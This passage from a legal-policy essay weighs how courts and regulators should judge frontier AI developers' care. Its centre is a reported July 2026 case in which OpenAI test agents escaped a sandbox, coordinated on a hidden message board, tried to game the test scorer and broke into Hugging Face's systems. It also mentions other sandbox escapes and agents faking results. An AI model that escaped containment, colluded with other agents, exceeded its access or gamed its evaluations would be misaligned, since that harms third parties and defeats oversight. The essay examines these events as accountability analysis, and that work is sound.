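Redaction matters less on some other subjects. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape the companies' control. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read both the redacted and unredacted drafts and asked Anthropic for further evidence. It acknowledged at the time that its methods would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review.

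A developer's need to keep secrets from rivals does not justify withholding them from a judge. Courts often handle trade secrets by letting only the judge, the lawyers and a few experts read them, and a regulator could restrict access in the same way. A regulator with legal powers could also decide which files to open and which employees to question, whereas METR needs the developer's permission.

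### The incentive not to investigate

A developer that expects a court to read its records has a reason not to create them. Ramakrishnan warns that a company's research into a danger may give plaintiffs the evidence they need to prove that the product can cause the injury and that the company knew. Proof that the company knew can lead to punitive damages, which a court adds to punish the defendant. He thinks the problem is especially serious for frontier AI because society depends heavily on the developers to discover the risks.

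Because victims must prove causation, a developer can even face less liability for a more dangerous kind of release. If a criminal uses a model through the developer's website, the developer's logs may show what happened. But if the developer publishes the model's weights, the criminal can run a private copy, and the victim may never find out which model he used. Under negligence law, the developer at least has to consider that a jury may find publishing the weights careless. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability would remove this deterrent, because liability would no longer depend on whether the developer was careless.

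Legislators could respond by making it cost developers more to remain ignorant of a harm than to know about it. Ramakrishnan suggests that a developer that loses a case should pay extra damages if it failed to look for the harm or did not employ independent investigators. After a catastrophe, directors and senior managers could be personally liable if the company had not employed independent investigators.

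In an invented example, a chatbot has already caused $50 million of harm. Without a study of the problem, the victims have a 20% chance of winning, but a study that confirmed the harm would raise this to 80%.

| | No study | Study confirms the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Victims' chance of winning | 20% | 80% |
| Expected damages under ordinary rules | $10 million | $40 million |
| Expected damages with an extra $200 million for failing to investigate | $50 million | $40 million |

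Under ordinary rules, the study would add $30 million to the company's expected damages, so a company that cared only about money would not commission it. With the extra damages, it would save the company $10 million, minus the cost of the study.

Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability rules can fully remove the incentive to stay ignorant, so he also wants a legal duty to investigate, backed by independent inspectors. This seems right, since an inspector who can order a test doesn't have to rely on the company to investigate voluntarily.

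Legislators could also protect some disclosures. Under a 2005 American law, hospitals can send analyses of their own mistakes to patient safety organisations. Patients generally can't use those analyses as evidence in court, but they can still use their medical records. A similar law for AI could protect the analysis a developer writes for a regulator after a near miss, but not its test results, computer logs or budget requests. If the law protected those too, a company could hide its most damaging evidence by sending it to the regulator.

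### Who has to prove the danger?

When a court can't tell whether a model is safe enough, the result depends on the burden of proof. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, and would not require model evaluators to have a licence.

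British safety law is much less favourable to the company. An inspector who believes that an activity risks serious injury can order it to stop, sometimes immediately, and an employer that objects has to appeal to a tribunal. An employer that is prosecuted must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

Suppose officials think a new model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that would kill 10,000 people, and the developer thinks the chance is far lower. Neither side can prove its estimate. The draft bill would allow the release, because officials could not show that a catastrophe was imminent. The ALARP standard would require the developer to justify leaving out any further safeguards, so the same uncertainty would weaken the developer's case.

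Anthropic's approach would make a government persuade a judge before banning a model, which is a useful protection. A ban can cost a company billions of dollars and deprive the public of a useful product, and a government might use the power to punish a company it disliked. But the law could require a judge's approval without requiring proof that the danger is imminent. The judge could ask officials for credible evidence of a serious risk, then require the developer, which holds most of the facts, to show that its safeguards are adequate.

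### When is deference justified?

A court or regulator has the most reason to defer when a developer is choosing between precautions that offer similar protection, recorded its reasons beforehand and let someone independent check the facts. Overruling the developer would then replace an informed choice with a less informed one. There is more reason to demand proof when the developer is deciding how much danger strangers must accept, or when the only support for its opinion comes from employees whose shares will rise in value if the model is released.

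| What the developer argues | Weight it deserves |
|---|---|
| One way of making the model refuse dangerous requests works better than another | A lot, if an outsider can repeat the tests |
| Moving researchers from one danger to another was sensible | A lot, if the company recorded its reasons at the time |
| A test it skipped would have revealed nothing new | Some, if staff examined the question before the release, but little if the argument first appears in a lawsuit |
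| The evidence is too sensitive to disclose | Some as a reason not to publish it, but none as a reason to withhold it from a judge |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | Very little, because other people bear most of it |

The proof a court or regulator requires should also depend on how much harm a mistake could do and whether anyone could undo it. If a developer wrongly judges that a new feature won't give users bad tax advice, it can withdraw the feature and pay for the losses, so a short note of its reasons may be enough. If it publishes the weights of a model that can help make a biological weapon, it can never recall every copy, so an independent expert should examine the full evidence before the release.

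## What do the tests say about the July 2026 OpenAI break-in?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody was reportedly hurt. OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR have published accounts of the break-in, and California has sued OpenAI over it, so the evidence for judging whether a frontier developer did enough is unusually good.

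### The break-in

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and ran the agents in a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet. The agents got out of that environment on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

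Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but the company did not yet know whose system it was. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and told the public on 21 July. Hugging Face later said that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI said that the incident did not affect customer data, but it was referring to its own customers.

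OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups, to study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents meant to work separately had set up a shared message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

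### California's suit

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. He says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and put growth ahead of safety.

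The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which protects rights that a whole community shares. It includes no negligence claim, so California could win or lose without any ruling on whether OpenAI took reasonable care. By contrast, two of the ten counts in Florida's June suit over ChatGPT are for negligence, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*.

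Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If the two counts cover the same kind of incident, the gap suggests that OpenAI told the public too little. It does not show how many of the incidents better precautions would have prevented.

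Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, remove the danger, repay any money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the violations. He also seeks a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two defendants would owe $400,000 between them, a trivial sum for OpenAI, which spends about $19 billion a quarter. If it instead counted 100,000 misled customers, they would owe $500 million. The court orders could still cost OpenAI more than the penalties by changing how it tests its models.

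Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. Pusateri said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the Attorney General's office.

The case is less than three weeks old, and Bonta's claims remain allegations. The most useful evidence for now is what OpenAI has admitted in its own reports.

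### What did OpenAI know beforehand?

OpenAI's reports describe several warnings.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to agents misusing an internal service during a hacking test, but they advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken control of that service, and shut it down |
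| 7 July | OpenAI restarted the tests after fixing the weaknesses it had found |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board |

OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. That is a weak excuse for the company as a whole, because two groups of its employees had already seen the board, one in May and one in June. European judges ask what a duty-holder knew or ought to have known. Even on the least demanding reading of that test, OpenAI ought to have drawn the obvious conclusions from information its staff already had.

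Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. An agent going online to find a missing file is much less alarming than 700 agents attacking another company, and OpenAI describes the break-in as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. Parts of the incident surprised one of the outside investigators, who called it "an absolutely wild incident" on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

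However, a duty-holder doesn't have to foresee the exact form of an accident. The Istanbul authorities did not need to know which huts the refuse would bury. By 5 July, OpenAI knew that agents built to test hacking skills had taken over one of its own systems, and some of its staff knew that agents had been getting online. It was not far-fetched that the agents would attack someone else's system next. There had also been a warning from another company. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Anthropic's Mythos model escaped from a closed test system in April when a researcher challenged it to, then went further than the researcher had asked.

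OpenAI has come close to accepting this criticism. In the technical report, it wrote that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a summary published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote that they "should have". The second wording is closer to admitting fault, although OpenAI qualified it with the same phrase about hindsight.

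The evidence therefore suggests that OpenAI knew enough to act, but the company has not made clear when its staff learned of an earlier incident. On 26 May, agents in a separate experiment used strangers' exposed credentials to create a page on Hugging Face. OpenAI says it has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack. If staff knew about the May incident before July, the attack was much easier to foresee.

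### Which precautions were available?

The precaution that would have taken the least effort was for the team that saw the message board in May to tell the leaders who handled the July incident. Those leaders would then have known that the agents were cooperating and getting online, not just misusing one service.

OpenAI could also have paused the tests for longer after 5 July. It shut down the service, revoked credentials, blocked the known weakness and notified the software's supplier. This might have been enough for an ordinary software fault, but OpenAI then restarted the same kind of agents on the same kind of task, and they found another way out within about a day.

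A third option was to monitor the tests. OpenAI already had automated monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. It used them on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is good evidence that monitoring had the "real prospect" of reducing the harm that the European Court of Human Rights requires.

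The evidence is less conclusive than it sounds, because OpenAI was describing its monitors as of August, after it had studied the break-in and improved its methods. The July monitors might have missed the attack. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and staff had let the test continue after the alert on 27 June. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

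OpenAI had a good reason for switching off some of its other safeguards, because a filter that blocks hacking would make it impossible to measure how well a model can hack. But that reason doesn't apply to monitors, which can watch a test without changing the result. It also applies less clearly to the instructions that tell a model to stay within its task. After the break-in, OpenAI found that agents could be over 100 times less likely to attack its infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. To justify leaving such instructions out, OpenAI would need to explain why they would have spoiled the test.

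The tasks were another problem. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Removing the unsolved tasks might have prevented much of the cheating, but some may be very hard rather than impossible, and a test needs hard tasks to measure stronger models. A better precaution would be to let an agent report that a task seems impossible and stop, which OpenAI is now training its models to do.

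British inspectors would probably start with the test environment, because they prefer removing a hazard to monitoring it. Agents in that environment needed an internal service with internet access to install software. OpenAI says it had balanced security against usefulness based on how it understood the threat at the time. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the service, so OpenAI can fairly say that it did not ignore a known flaw. But a company testing how well its models discover unknown flaws should expect them to find some. OpenAI has since removed the service from that environment.

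In an August letter, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues asked OpenAI to stop its advanced hacking evaluations "unless and until" it showed that it could conduct them "in a controlled and responsible way". A short halt would have been reasonable, but a long one could make the public less safe, because a developer needs these tests to decide which safeguards a model requires before release.

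### What would the precautions have cost?

OpenAI says its response to the break-in has required "substantial engineering effort, at significant cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no figure. That cost also includes rebuilding its systems, so it is a poor guide to what the missing precautions would have cost in early July.

The outside investigation gives a rough idea of what monitoring would cost. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of computing credits, mostly to study about 1,300 very long records of what individual agents did. That is about $300 per agent. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and studying 30,000 of them this closely would cost about $9 million, or less than 0.05% of what OpenAI spends in a quarter. Routine monitoring should cost less, because a monitor can ignore most of what an agent does.

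Suppose, for illustration, that a careful engineer in early July would have estimated a 10% chance of a break-in at another company, and that monitoring would have halved that chance. Suppose also that telling the right people would have cost $10,000 in staff time and halved the chance too.

| Precaution | Assumed cost | Required by the Hand formula if a break-in would do more harm than | Required by ALARP, at a factor of ten, if it would do more harm than |
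|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the right people | $10,000 | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| Monitoring every agent closely | $9 million | $180 million | $18 million |

Both standards would almost certainly require the warning, but they could differ on the monitoring. Hugging Face has not put a figure on its losses, but that figure alone would not determine whether the monitoring was required, because the engineer would also have had to consider worse outcomes, such as agents breaking into a hospital.

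It is harder to estimate what a longer pause would have delayed. OpenAI now says the model behind most of the attack was a research prototype it never intended to release. If so, another week without tests would have delayed research but probably not a product. In July, however, OpenAI called it a "pre-release model", which sounds like something it planned to sell. OpenAI's internal launch schedule would show whether a longer pause would have put a release date at risk.

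### Could OpenAI plead a lack of resources?

OpenAI's public defence doesn't rely on a shortage of money, staff or chips. The closest thing to evidence of a shortage is a Reuters report quoted in the letter from the attorneys general. Four people familiar with OpenAI's model training told Reuters that the company often runs several evaluations at once, which produce so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up.

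That would be a real shortage of attention, but OpenAI created it by choosing how many tests to run. It could have run half as many agents at a time and checked them properly. South African judges would also look at the company's whole budget, and a $9 million monitoring bill would seem small next to it.

OpenAI could argue more convincingly that it had limited computing power for monitors and used it first on the training runs and coding agents that seemed most important. A court should respect a choice like that if the company recorded its reasons. But the agents in this case were practising hacking with some of their safeguards off, so they look like an obvious priority. OpenAI would need a record from before July explaining why it put off monitoring them.

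Soon after the break-in, OpenAI found the resources to move staff to security and safety. It also now requires monitoring for every training run and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Similarly, Russia's money for mudslide defences became available only after people had died. American courts generally don't accept later repairs as proof of earlier carelessness, because that would discourage companies from making repairs, but they may accept them as evidence that a precaution was feasible.

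### Is it a defence that every developer has this problem?

Good evidence supports OpenAI's claim that the problem is widespread. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI laboratories can no longer guarantee, under current systems, that agents won't escape their test environments. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. Anthropic, Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered other companies' systems during tests.

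If nobody can prevent every escape, one escape doesn't prove carelessness. But OpenAI restarted its tests without understanding what its agents had been doing, and escapes by rivals' agents don't explain that decision.

Even if other developers had the same problem, that would not show that they took the same precautions as OpenAI. To rely on industry custom, OpenAI would have to show that careful rivals also ran hacking tests without monitors, or would have restarted them after two days. Even that would not be conclusive, because Hand held in *The T.J. Hooper* that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. Little is publicly known about how other developers monitored such tests in July 2026.

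OpenAI's own practice may be the more damaging comparison, because it already monitored most of its coding agents and can't easily call monitoring untried or impractical. If Bonta proves that OpenAI also broke its internal policies, the case would resemble *Mashongwa*, in which the South African railway lost because it had ignored its own rule about closing train doors.

### What records would a court need?

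The most important records are those that show what the team did with its discovery in May, why staff let the test continue on 27 June, and who approved the restart on 7 July. A judge would want messages and notes written at the time, not explanations written after OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July.

OpenAI's public reports contain little of this. A critical commentary, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, says the company's account includes none of its employees' reasoning. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents, so it may publish more.

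The outside investigation doesn't establish whether OpenAI's managers took enough care, because its findings are about why the agents attacked. OpenAI limited it to events between 26 June and 13 July, and excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. The three researchers spent six days at the company and relied heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, to read the records. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also admit that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, but they stand by their findings.

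The letter from the attorneys general is a better guide to what a court would need. They asked OpenAI to preserve all material about earlier intrusions, its safety procedures for evaluations, and any "concerns, complaints, or recommendations" about extra safeguards, including more human monitoring. If an engineer asked for monitors on these tests and a manager refused, that exchange could decide a negligence case. A record showing that nobody had thought of adding monitors would be better for the manager, but not much better for the company.

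Bonta says OpenAI has not handed over enough in response to his subpoenas. He alleges that it sent public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. A judge can settle the dispute by ordering the company to produce the documents. Other laws may not help much, because SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, according to KQED, and Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that carried out most of it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

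### Where do the tests agree?

The table applies each test's reasoning to the two decisions that look worst for OpenAI. None of the results is a finding, and only negligence law could directly apply to a claim by Hugging Face.

| Test | Restarting on 7 July | Running the tests without monitors | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| European human rights law | Against OpenAI on knowledge, but no known threat to life | Against OpenAI on whether the measure could have helped, with the same limit | Evidence that lives were at risk |
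| South African review of scarce resources | Against OpenAI | Against OpenAI, unless it can prove a real shortage | Details of its staff, chips and priorities |
| ALARP | Against OpenAI, which would have to justify not waiting | Against OpenAI, which would have to justify the omission | Proof that the cost was grossly disproportionate |
| Negligence | Probably against OpenAI | Uncertain | The cost of monitoring, the risk as it looked in July, and Hugging Face's losses |

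The tests' results are most consistent on the restart. OpenAI itself chose to restart after recent warnings, and waiting until it understood them would probably have been a small burden compared with the danger. The results differ more on monitoring because the tests treat missing evidence differently. If nobody could establish what monitoring would have cost, OpenAI would lose under ALARP, but in a negligence case the gap would count against Hugging Face.

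The tests also cover different kinds of harm. The European test for operational measures requires a real and immediate risk to life, and Britain's 1974 Act protects people's health and safety, not their data. Negligence law can cover damage to a company, but it seldom compensates purely financial loss. If Hugging Face mainly lost engineers' time and some customers' trust, it might recover nothing even after proving that OpenAI had been careless.
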